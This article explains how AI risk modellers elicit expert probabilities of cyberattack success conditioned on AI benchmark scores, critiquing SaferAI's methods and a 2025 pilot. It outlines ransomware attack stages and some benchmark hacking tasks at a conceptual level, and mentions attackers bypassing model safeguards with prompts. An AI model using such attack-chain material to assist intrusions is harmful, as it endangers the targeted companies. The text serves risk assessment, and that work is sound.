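# Eliciting probabilities of harm from experts, given AI capability scores

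## Risk models, test scores and expert probabilities

Quantitative AI risk modelling is a young branch of risk assessment in which modellers try to quantify the harm that people may do with AI systems, or that the systems may do on their own. Recorded harms are few and the records are patchy, so the modellers question specialists, such as security professionals. They ask how likely attackers would be to get through a given stage of an attack if they had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given level of difficulty. From the answers, the modellers build a *score-to-harm mapping*, a function that takes an AI system's test score and returns a probability or an amount of harm.

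### From capability thresholds to expected harm

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to certain precautions once a system reaches specified capabilities. For instance, a model crosses one threshold that OpenAI set in 2025 if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. When testers conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, the company tightens security or restricts access. This process doesn't estimate how many attacks to expect, how many would succeed, or how much harm they would do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that the thresholds concern capabilities, which are only the source of a risk. A company that has never estimated the harm also cannot show that its precautions reduce it enough.

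AI capability tests count solved tasks, whereas aviation rules limit how often dangerous failures may occur. The American regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one such event in 114,155 aircraft-years. Some AI law has moved towards describing risk in terms of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's Senate Bill 53 as obliging developers to assess risks that could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage.

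Most of the testing uses *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Even safety benchmarks seldom distinguish how severe a harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 of them and finds only 36 that do. The same paper shows how far a test rate can be from a real-world rate. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, responded safely to 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and failed on 2.2%. Multiplying that failure rate by the estimated prevalence of such prompts in real use, 5 in 10,000, gives about 1 failure per 100,000 prompts. How much harm these failures cause depends on how many people use the system and what happens to them after a bad answer.

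### The risk equation

A *risk model* is a chain or network of events that leads from a source of danger to a harm, with a number attached to each part. Nuclear engineers worked out the approach in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published. They broke the failure of a reactor into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results. Murray and colleagues carry the idea over to AI and define risk as a product of three terms: how often somebody sets the chain of events in motion, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. For deliberate misuse they split the first term in two, since AI might draw in new attackers or might let the existing ones work faster. That gives

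$$H = N \times a \times p \times L$$

where *H* is the expected harm in a year, *N* the number of attackers, *a* the attempts each of them makes in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* the loss from one success.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) fills in this equation for nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and hopes for a ransom of around $100,000.

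To estimate *N*, the team starts from roughly 700 "affiliates", groups that rent their ransomware from its developers. It assumes that about 200 of them have the right size and skill, that 40% of those 200 target companies of this size, and that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data. It then keeps the 29% that get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups. The team admits that several of these fractions are guesses, so its range for *N* is wide, from 1 to 40. For *a*, it settles on 200 attempts per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500. The figure of 200 is a compromise between what ten people could manage (about 150) and what the historical record suggests (about 350).

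There are around 2,000 attempts a year. Each consists of steps such as getting in, gaining administrator rights, moving across the network, copying the data out and encrypting it. In this model, an attempt fails if any step fails. The remaining figures are invented to show the arithmetic: there are five steps, each works half the time if the previous one worked, and a successful attempt costs the victim $200,000.

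| | Without useful AI | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups (*N*) | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year (*a*) | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of each of five steps | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that all five succeed (*p*) | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Successful attacks per year | about 63 | about 156 |
| Loss per success, dollars (*L*) | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected harm per year, dollars (*H*) | 12.5 million | 31.1 million |

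The invented success rate is not absurd. It implies about six victims per group per year. Murray and colleagues calculate roughly three per affiliate for the ransomware operation LockBit and roughly six for its rival RansomHub, assuming that the two had similar numbers of affiliates.

Each part of the model that needs a value is a *node*. The example has eight: the number of groups, the attempts, the five steps and the loss. A node's *baseline* is its value when attackers get no useful help from AI, and *uplift* is the change from the baseline that access to an AI system causes. Uplift can be stated as a difference (ten percentage points on each step) or as a ratio (harm rises by a factor of 2.5), so it helps to check which one an author means. Modest gains on every step multiply, so the harm more than doubles even though no step in the table improves by more than ten percentage points. If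 AI made a single step certain to succeed and left the other four unchanged, the harm would exactly double. Uplift may also appear in the other nodes, as more groups, more attempts or larger losses.

Baselines are hard to establish. Murray and colleagues take most of theirs from crime statistics for the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect such AI-free data to become scarce as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders cannot see.

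With ranges as wide as 1 to 40 groups, a single product would give a false air of precision. The modellers therefore treat each node as a spread of possible values. A computer draws one value for every node, multiplies them, and repeats the draw many times, and the results form a distribution of yearly harm. Something can still go missing in the multiplication. If attacks become more likely to succeed, more criminals will presumably try them, so *N* and *p* will tend to rise together, and then

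$$E[N p] = E[N]\,E[p] + \mathrm{Cov}(N, p)$$

where *E* stands for an average and the covariance term is positive. A model that leaves the term out gives too low an estimate on this count, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does leave it out. Defenders who respond to a wave of attacks would pull the other way.

### Conditional probability

The chance of one event supposing that another has occurred is a conditional probability, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B". The steps of the attack already relied on it. A burglar's chance of opening the safe means little until one supposes that he is in the house, and the 50% for each step was likewise the chance of that step given the previous one. This is why the five numbers can simply be multiplied, even though the steps depend on one another. Because one failure ends the attack, success at any step implies success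 at all the steps before it, so an expert has to keep only the preceding step in mind. Writing *s* with a number for each step and *B* for the AI system's benchmark result, Murray and colleagues ask their experts for

$$P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

at several values of *B*. A measurable quantity that plays the part of *B*, on which modellers make a node's value depend, is a *key risk indicator*, or indicator for short. It is usually a benchmark result.

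Swapping the two events in a conditional probability can change its value greatly. Imagine 200 AI systems, each in use for one year. Forty score high on a hacking benchmark and 160 score low. Criminals use ten of the 200 in a serious attack, and eight of the ten are high scorers. The probability that a high scorer is used in an attack is then 20%, while the probability that a system used in an attack is a high scorer is 80%.

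- P(high score | harm) is 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- P(harm | high score) is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

A person who reads reports of AI-assisted attacks, and notices that the attackers nearly always had a high-scoring system, has learned something about the 80%. A company about to release a high-scoring system needs the 20%. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other, but only for someone who also knows how common harm is overall (10 in 200, or 5%) and how common high scores are (40 in 200, or 20%):

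$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{high score}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.20$$

Nobody has measured the overall rate of harm from AI well. In this example, experts who answer the question in the wrong direction because vivid incidents come to mind first would overstate the danger fourfold.

A second problem is that "the probability of harm" is ambiguous. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year can be high, because it accumulates over users and time. Similarly, in the ransomware example, a single attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, but a group has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in its 200 attempts if the attempts are independent. Both figures could be called "the probability of a successful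 attack", so a question to an expert has to specify the event, the period and the attacker.

### Why experts, and why a score

Nobody has data that connect a benchmark score to an attacker's results, as Murray and colleagues state explicitly. The most direct evidence would come from *uplift studies*, experiments that compare people's performance on a task with and without an AI system. These are expensive, and some are impossible because researchers cannot recruit a top-tier state hacking unit to attack real espionage targets. They also cover only systems that already exist. Incident records are of limited help. Jackson and colleagues note that the public databases of software vulnerabilities typically omit whether AI played any part, even where other sources confirm that it did.

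The remaining option is *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from people's judgment. Nuclear regulators have long used it for failures too rare to count. Experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to start from, as Jackson and colleagues observe, so the organisers supply past cases and baseline figures along with the questions.

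The procedure is slow. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten nodes at each of five score levels, with ranges and reasons, and then go through a second round. Murray and colleagues estimate the burden at up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. If the questions were about a named AI system, its developer might well have replaced it by the time the panel finished. Questions about a benchmark score avoid this problem, because when a new system comes out, somebody can run the benchmark and read the probabilities off the existing mapping. The experts can also consider scores that no system has reached yet, which gives some warning of the risks a more capable system would pose.

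The mapping holds attackers and defences fixed as the experts pictured them when they answered. It also relies on a given score meaning the same thing for next year's system as for this year's. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had little faith in benchmarks used generically, which they saw as evidence that a capability exists but as poor evidence of how likely or how damaging its use would be.

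"Elicitation" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. AI testers use *capability elicitation* to mean getting an AI system to show its full ability in a test, with good prompts, suitable software tools and enough attempts. This determines the score, while expert elicitation determines the probability that goes with it. If testers make too little effort (under-elicitation), the system scores below its real ability and the user of the mapping reads off too low a risk, however good the experts were.

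### Who builds the models, and what the EU Code requires

The field is small. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, produced both the general method and the nine cyberattack models. Jackson and others at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley have proposed a different design, a network of causes and defences that shows whether a risk has crossed a preset limit. A team at Google DeepMind estimates how far AI lowers the cost of the most expensive steps in an attack, whereas SaferAI estimates the chance of success. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote both SaferAI papers and Jackson and colleagues' account of the field's open problems, so that account is partly a self-assessment, though a fairly candid one. In the cyberattack report, Murray and colleagues also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

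Regulation has created demand for this work. AI companies can voluntarily use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in effect the most advanced ones. Jackson and colleagues report that the Code calls on signatories to model systemic risks, under Measure 3.3, and to estimate them, using "state of the art" methods. Under the chapter's general principles, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk by less advanced means. The Code does not define the state of the art in risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among researchers either. It is therefore unsettled whether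 a panel of experts and a benchmark would satisfy the requirement.

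## What the probability is conditioned on

In the expression $P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$, the experts estimate the probability and the modellers specify *B*, the AI system's capability. A percentage alone is a poor way to specify *B*, because a security professional who hears that a system scored 48% on a hacking test learns little about what it can do without knowing which tasks it solved. SaferAI therefore names a task and asks the expert to imagine a system that can solve that task and all easier ones, but few harder ones. This only works if the expert can picture the tasks and someone can rank them by difficulty.

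### Which benchmarks qualify

Murray and colleagues give six criteria in their general method:

- *Unsaturated.* The best systems score well below the maximum, so the test can still tell them apart.
- *Accepted by researchers.* Citations and a place on influential leaderboards serve as rough signs of this.
- *Relevant.* The tasks resemble what happens in the risk scenario, and specialists confirm this before anyone estimates anything.
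- *Statically scored.* A fixed rule marks the answers. If an AI system does the marking, a change of marker makes old scores useless for comparison.
- *Realistic and self-contained.* An expert can conclude something from a system's breaking into a server, but would have to combine a great many multiple-choice answers to learn as much.
- *Rankable by difficulty.* A system that solves a hard task should also solve the easier ones.

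They regard the last three as simplifications that later work could drop. For the cyberattack models, they reviewed 24 benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They often rejected the others because the tests are multiple-choice or marked by a language model. Relying on fixed marking probably favours technical skills over persuasion, because a program can check whether an AI system has obtained a password, but it takes a human or an AI judge to decide whether a phishing email is convincing.

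### Cybench and BountyBench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams race to break into deliberately flawed systems. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. Each task hides a secret string, the flag, and an AI system scores 1 if it obtains the flag and 0 if it doesn't. In one task, the target is a website that asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The site's source files reveal the username and password (both are "admin"), and a bug in how the site compares values lets an attacker bypass the one-time code.

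Because people competed on the same tasks, each task has a *first solve time*, the time the fastest human team took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024 and found that first solve time predicted the results well. Without hints, the models solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the other tasks succeeded. A ladder of difficulty needs a similarly clear break between the tasks models solve and the tasks they don't.

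First solve time is still a noisy measure of difficulty, since it reflects the fastest team and not a typical one. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave five Cybench tasks to a small panel of security experts. Some objected that a task can take a long time because it is tedious or depends on a small piece of specialised knowledge.

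Many organisations pay outsiders who find and report flaws in software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws that earned such rewards, ranging from $10 to $30,485. Each flaw is used in three tasks. In Detect, the AI system receives the code and must find a flaw and write a working attack. In Exploit, it also receives a description of the flaw, and in Patch it must repair the code. The SaferAI team uses only Detect, which it considers the hardest task and the most relevant to its scenarios.

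The software in a Detect task may contain several flaws, and the AI system may attack any of them. To identify which flaw an attack used, the marking program runs it on the original software and then on repaired copies. If the attack works on the original and fails on a repaired copy, it must have relied on the flaw that the repair removed. For example, Lunary, one of the 25 software systems, let any user delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. An attack that exploits this flaw deletes the project on the original and fails on the copy with an ownership check. Attacks that crash the server or destroy data also count. The best AI system that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 solved 5 of the 40 Detect tasks (12.5%), with up to three attempts at each.

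### Ranking the tasks

BountyBench has no first solve times. Zhang and colleagues make a task easier by giving the AI system more information about the flaw, but that doesn't rank the 40 flaws by difficulty. Murray and colleagues found that the size of the reward doesn't always match difficulty, so instead of ordering the tasks by reward, they had a language model order them in four ways: giving each task a difficulty score, estimating how long a human would need, repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and repeatedly picking the hardest one left.

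They merged the four orderings with the Borda count, a voting rule. In each ordering a task earns one point for every task ranked easier than it, and the totals set the final order. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Ordering | File deletion | Server crash | Request smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated human time | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Picking the easiest | 1 | 0 | 2 |
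| Picking the hardest | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 7 |

File deletion ranks as the easiest task, although one ordering placed the server crash below it. The points reflect only position, so a task that takes a hundred times as long as the one ranked just below it still gets only one more point. Voting also can't remove a mistake that all four orderings share, which is a real possibility when a language model produces them all. To guard against this, the team compared part of the ranking with a security expert's ordering.

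The final list has 47 entries, seven more than the benchmark's paper describes. One title, which names a flaw in the software MLflow that lets attackers run their own code, appears at both positions 31 and 45. Either two different flaws share that title, or the same flaw is listed twice and its rank is uncertain by 14 places.

### One benchmark for each node

Each node depends on only one of the two benchmarks, whichever has more tasks relevant to it. Each benchmark has five difficulty levels, so using both would mean 25 combinations of levels for every node instead of five levels.

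In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues use BountyBench for getting in, running code and gaining administrator rights. They also use it for the number of groups and the number of attempts, which they expect to vary with how well the early steps go. They use Cybench for movement across the network, encryption, extorting a payment, and the two kinds of loss (ransom and recovery costs). Some of these matches are loose. They use Cybench for movement because a few of its tasks involve several servers, and for ransom negotiation because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well the attackers could encrypt the data, which might affect whether the victim pays. They concede that neither benchmark suits negotiation, and that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either.

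They found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into handing over access), even though one of their nine scenarios is a phishing attack. They assume that hacking skill gives some indication of skill at deception. If it gives none, $P(s \mid B)$ should be the same at every value of *B*, though not necessarily equal to the baseline, since a system that fails every hacking task may still write excellent phishing emails. An expert whose probabilities rise with the score is assuming that AI systems that are good at hacking tend to be good at persuasion too.

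### The hardest task solved

In the pilot study, Murray and colleagues asked how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with an AI system if a given Cybench task was the hardest the system could solve. The participants wanted to know whether "solve" meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. The researchers later discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

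The general method, which came out after the pilot, defines the condition more exactly. Experts assume that the AI system solves the named task more than nine times out of ten, also solves the tasks ranked easier, and mostly fails or makes mistakes on anything harder. Murray and colleagues encourage the experts to infer what else such a system could do rather than dwell on the skills that this one task requires.

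Under this definition, every level includes the levels below it, so an expert's probability of a successful attack should never fall as the named task gets harder. But the task's content can also affect the estimate. One participant in the pilot gave 45% for a system whose limit was Network Tools (first solve time 42 minutes) and 40% for one whose limit was Unbreakable (123 minutes), reasoning that Unbreakable was more tedious and took less creativity. These estimates are inconsistent, because a system that has reached Unbreakable can also solve Network Tools, though the participant's comparison of the two tasks may well be sound.

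Murray and colleagues define the baseline on the same scale of task difficulty, as a world in which attackers either have no AI or have AI that can't solve even the easiest task on the scale. They support this by noting that in May 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved only 12.5% of Cybench. But 12.5% is five tasks, so models could already solve some of the easier tasks during the years that supplied the baseline data. The baseline is still defensible if criminals were getting little out of those models, but benchmark scores don't measure that.

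### From a percentage to a named task

The best BountyBench performer of 2025, OpenAI's o3 model running in the Codex coding tool, solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. It solved only four of the 40 tasks easier than the hardest one it solved, and neither of the two easiest. The condition is therefore false for this system, whichever task it names.

Murray and colleagues get round this by adding up the positions, which gives 113. They then look for an imaginary system that solves tasks strictly in order and has about the same total. That means finding the largest *k* for which

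$$1 + 2 + \dots + k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2} \le 113$$

Fourteen tasks give 105 and fifteen give 120, so they treat the real system as one that solves the first 14. Finally they round down to the nearest *anchor*, one of the few score levels at which the experts gave values. Other rules are just as easy to defend, and they give very different readings:

| Rule | Position reached | Nearest anchor at or below it (human panel) |
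|---|---|---|
| Every task up to this point solved | 0 | none |
| Number of tasks solved | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of positions | 14 | 13 or 3 |
| Hardest task solved | 41 | 31 |

The "13 or 3" comes from an inconsistency in the cyberattack report. Its worked example uses a flaw in the chat program LibreChat as the anchor and gives the flaw's position as 13. But the report's list of anchors includes only one LibreChat flaw, at position 16, and position 13 in the full ranking of 47 tasks is a different LibreChat flaw. If 16 is correct, the anchor is above position 14 and the team's rule leads down to position 3, a much easier task. The rule also treats positions as amounts, so that solving task 41 counts as much as solving tasks 20 and 21 together, which a Borda ranking does not justify.

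For Cybench, the team had no task-by-task results, only Anthropic's published figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model had solved 55% of 37 tasks, or about 20. The team assumed that it would have failed the other five of the 42 tasks in Cybench's online repository, which lowers the score to 48%, and that the 20 tasks it solved were the easiest. The hardest of those 20 has a first solve time of 45 minutes. Rounding down for the human panel gives an anchor of 11 minutes.

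Anthropic had also split the results by difficulty. The model solved 99% of tasks below 21 minutes, 50% of those from 21 to 90 minutes and 14% of those above 90. Counting only the easy group leads to the 11-minute anchor again, and so does adding half of the middle group. Murray and colleagues describe the methods as almost perfectly consistent. For the human panel, much of that consistency comes from the rounding. The next anchor after 11 minutes is the 24th task, so any system that solves 11 to 23 tasks, a score of 26% to 55%, gets the 11-minute anchor.

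The 50% for the middle group also doesn't show how reliably the model solves each task, which the condition depends on. Half of the group passes the nine-in-ten test if the model solves half of the tasks every time and never solves the others, but none of it passes if the model solves each task half the time. The BountyBench result is more generous still, since it allows three attempts per task.

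### Access, date and defences

Even if a system matched the named task perfectly, the experts would have to make many of their own assumptions about the circumstances of its use. One unknown is whether attackers can get access to the system. The pilot asked only about attackers who already had access, either because they had used prompts to get around its safeguards or because they held a copy of the model. Murray and colleagues likewise assume complete access in the cyberattack report, and suggest that a later version could multiply its estimates by the probability of getting access.

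It matters what one multiplies. Suppose that a step succeeds 25% of the time without AI (the pilot's baseline) and 45% with it, and that attackers obtain access half the time. Those who fail to obtain it still have their old methods, so

$$P(s) = 0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.35$$

A half-effective safeguard should halve only the 20-point uplift from AI. Halving the full 45% would give 22.5%, which would mean that the safeguard left criminals worse off than if AI had never existed.

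The date is also loosely specified. The general method covers the next 12 months, but the mapping is meant to apply to systems that don't exist yet. If one system reaches a given score in 2026 and another reaches it in 2029, their users will face different software and different security products. Participants in the pilot asked what level of defence to assume, how skilled the criminals were at using AI, and how long they had to finish the step. The cyberattack report answers some of this by describing the group and the victim in detail. It leaves out how defenders would respond to AI, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt it faster. That assumption is reasonable for the first months after a system appears, but weaker for a mapping that people will consult years later.

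### Evidence about the world, or a change to one attacker's tools

The condition can be read in two ways. On the *evidential* reading, the expert supposes that AI systems with this score exist and infers what else is probably true: it is later than today, other systems are about as good, and many defenders use them. On the *causal* reading, the expert imagines today's world unchanged, except that the attacker has the system. Statisticians write the first as $P(s \mid B)$ and the second as $P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(B))$, where "do" means that $B$ is set by intervention rather than observed.

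SaferAI's wording varies between the two. The pilot's question describes the attacker as "using the LLM" (the language model), which suggests a change of tools. In the general method, the system "is available in the scenario", which could mean either. The cyberattack report compares a baseline "world" with one in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI.

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Companies have either old defences or new ones that themselves use AI, and an attack step succeeds at these rates:

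| | Old defences | New defences |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 50% | 30% |
| Attacker with AI | 70% | 45% |

Today 10% of companies have the new defences. By the time an AI system reaches the score in question, 60% will have them. Without AI, today's attacker succeeds 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48% of the time. The two readings then give

$$P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(B)) = 0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.675$$

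$$P(s \mid B) = 0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.55$$

Two experts who agree on every fact can report different rises, one of almost 20 points and the other of 7, because they read the question differently. If 90% of companies had the new defences by then, the evidential answer would be 47.5%, slightly below today's rate, even though AI helps the attacker against either kind of defence. A panel's average would mix the two readings according to how many members happened to use each.

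The evidential answer can also be higher than the causal one. Systems with a high score may arrive together with cheap criminal services built on them, which would raise the evidential estimate of the number of attacker groups. The narrow causal reading hardly makes sense for that node, because giving one existing group a better tool doesn't change how many groups there are. Experts have to think about a whole population of criminals when they estimate *N* but may think about a single group when they estimate each step, and the model multiplies the results.

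The right reading depends on the decision. An insurer setting next year's premiums needs to know how many attacks will succeed under next year's actual conditions, including defences. A company deciding whether to release a system needs to know how much the release would change the risk, which a comparison with a world without AI doesn't show. If rivals already sell systems with the same score, that change may be small even where the total risk is large.

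Clearer wording would settle much of this. A causal question could read: "Companies defend themselves as they did in 2025, and this one group gains unrestricted use of the system. How likely is the step to succeed?" An evidential question could read: "Suppose that by the end of 2027 somebody has released such a system. What share of these groups' attempts in 2028 will get past this step?" The evidential question has the advantage that its answers can be checked against what happens, if somebody has kept records. The causal question describes a world in which only one group's tools have changed, which nobody will observe outside an experiment.

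## Asking at a few score levels and filling in between

Modellers must decide how many score levels to ask experts about. An expert who answered for each of Cybench's 40 tasks, at each of the ten nodes in the ransomware model, would face 400 questions per round. SaferAI asks at about five score levels, called anchors, and fills in the rest with a curve or a rule. Most real systems score between two anchors, so the probability that a company or regulator reads off the mapping usually comes from that curve or rule rather than directly from an expert.

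### Choosing the anchors

For the pilot, Murray and colleagues picked five Cybench tasks that involve attack rather than defence, relate to writing malware, and cover a wide range of difficulty. The tasks' first solve times are 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. The researchers left out four Cybench tasks that took human teams longer than 330 minutes, which they judged less relevant to malware.

In the general method, the modellers pick tasks at fixed intervals along the difficulty ranking, then check each task's neighbours. They swap in a neighbour if it adds skills the sample lacks, and widen the search until the sample is varied enough. The anchor tasks given to the human panel in the cyberattack report are not evenly spaced. They are at positions 3, 16, 31, 42 and 47 in the BountyBench ranking, and 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38 in the Cybench ranking.

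The spacing of the anchors affects how steeply the estimates appear to rise. In Murray and colleagues' study, experts' estimates rose more sharply from the easiest anchor to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to the nodes that depend on it. Or its five anchors may cover a wider range of difficulty, in which case the steeper rise comes from the choice of tasks. The modellers use the same five anchors for every node tied to a benchmark, although they would prefer different ones for each node.

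### Wording and background material

The pilot's question named the hardest task that a system could solve. Murray and colleagues illustrate the general method with a looser wording, about a system that "could perform all tasks up to task X". Read literally, the looser wording includes systems that solve the whole benchmark, even at the easiest anchor. Suppose half the systems that can solve an easy task can solve nothing harder and give attackers a 30% chance of success, while the other half can also solve the hard tasks and give them a 60% chance. At the easy anchor, experts should answer 30% under the strict wording and 45% under the loose one. The two wordings are equivalent at the hardest anchor, so the loose one flattens the curve.

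Experts also need to know what the named task involves. Cybench's public files described only some tasks, so the pilot team wrote a new description for each, with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of Cybench's creators checked them. Frog WAF, the 330-minute task, involves a web application behind a strict firewall. Its description lists the characters and words that the firewall blocks, the skills needed, and the route to a solution.

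The experts in the pilot also received the 25% baseline, which professional forecasters had produced in a separate study. Experts in the later study received the full risk model. The organisers suggested what to consider for each type of node. For the number of attackers or attempts, experts should consider both faster work by existing criminals and the arrival of less skilled ones. For a step in the attack, they should ask which defences would still hold against a more capable system.

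Giving experts a number may pull their answers towards it. In the pilot, all seven experts whose answers appear in the paper gave final estimates between 25.5% and 30% for the easiest task. Those estimates may have been right, since the task involves reading a malicious script and finding two hidden strings, which a competent criminal can do without help.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice false baselines. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario by 20 to 65 points, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. For example, they had raised the chance of running the attackers' code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and he proposed 60%. The test shows that a forewarned specialist can catch large errors. It did not measure how far an unwarned expert's estimate would move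 towards a baseline that is wrong by ten points.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects answers with the *IDEA protocol*, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in rounds and sees the group's answers in between. Murray and colleagues describe four steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the material alone, answers every question and writes down the reasons.
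2. *Discuss.* The organisers summarise the first answers by their median, so that one extreme answer has little effect, and lead a discussion of the questions on which experts disagree most.
3. *Estimate.* The experts receive a summary of the discussion and answer again. Nobody has to change an answer.
4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

Experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The last step is a calculation because the procedure, unlike some Delphi studies, does not aim for consensus.

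A full answer gives, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The range describes the expert's uncertainty about the average success rate, not the variation between attacks. An expert who is sure that attacks always succeed against half of all companies and never succeed against the other half should give a narrow range around 50%.

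The modellers then turn the four numbers into a probability distribution. Suppose an expert gives a range of 25% to 60%, a best guess of 40% and a confidence of 80%. A beta distribution, a curve confined to values between 0 and 100%, fits these answers well with parameters 5 and 7. It peaks at 40% and has 79% of its area between 25% and 60%. Its mean is 5/12, or 41.7%, slightly above the best guess because the range extends further above that guess than below it. Murray and colleagues point out that experts tend to report the most likely value and that averaging most likely values across people is statistically unsound, so they fit the whole distribution before averaging.

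Attempts and dollars have no natural ceiling. For these the team uses a related distribution called PERT, with the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely one. If a group makes at least 75 attempts a year, at most 500 and most likely 200, the mean is 229.

To combine the experts' answers, the computer picks one expert at random for each draw and uses that person's values for all nodes. This keeps each expert's answers together. For example, suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives 80% for each step while another gives 20%. Their probabilities for the whole attack are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging their answers step by step first would give 50% for each step and only 25% for the attack.

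### The pilot of March 2025

The pilot compressed the procedure into a two-hour online workshop. The experts considered criminals who had used targeted phishing emails to get into a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and now had to develop and deploy their malware. Each task took 15 minutes: seven and a half to read and give a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half to revise. The experts gave a single number each time instead of the four-part answer.

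Murray and colleagues invited twenty people who worked on both AI and security, and eleven accepted. Two of them could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered everything. Two of the seven had misread the question, and the team discarded their answers. One of the named participants is also an author of the paper.

The published table of raw answers numbers the experts from 1 to 7, and those of experts 2 and 6 stop after the second task. The paper does not identify the two people it excluded. They may be experts 2 and 6. Expert 6 first gave 75% for the easiest task, which looks like a misreading, and then revised it to 30%. But experts 2 and 6 may also be the two who left early, in which case the table omits the excluded pair. Either way, the same five complete rows remain. Their second estimates are as follows:

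| First solve time of hardest task | Expert 1 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 28% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 45% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 40% | 32% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 35.4% |
| 244 minutes | 60% | 55% | 60% | 33% | 33% | 48.2% |
| 330 minutes | 70% | 70% | 75% | 38% | 38% | 58.2% |

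The paper reports a probability of 30 to 35% for the AI systems of the time, an uplift of 5 to 10 points. This is consistent with the table. British and American government testers had found that models such as OpenAI's o1 reliably solved most of the tasks up to 32 minutes, and a straight line between the first two averages gives about 33% at 32 minutes. The same line gives 28% at 11 minutes, the limit in the Cybench creators' own tests.

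For systems that saturate Cybench, the paper reports a probability of 40 to 65%. The top anchor was the Frog WAF task, so "saturate" here means solving tasks of up to 330 minutes, not the whole benchmark. At that anchor, two experts gave final answers of 38%, two gave 70% and one gave 75%, so all five answers fall outside the reported range. The range describes where the panel's average might lie, but a reader could easily take it for the range of expert opinion.

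The split matches the discussion groups, with experts 1, 3 and 4 in one and experts 5 and 7 in the other. The first group came to see the hard tasks as close to real malware work, while the second saw them as isolated puzzles. Each group discussed only its own answers. On the 244-minute task, the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points before the discussion to 25 points after it, mainly because expert 3 moved from 40% to 55% to join the others in the first group. Experts 5 and 7 finished with identical answers on four of the five tasks. The five experts' opinions are therefore hard to treat as independent, and a joint discussion at the end would have shown whether either group could persuade the other.

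### The nine-expert study

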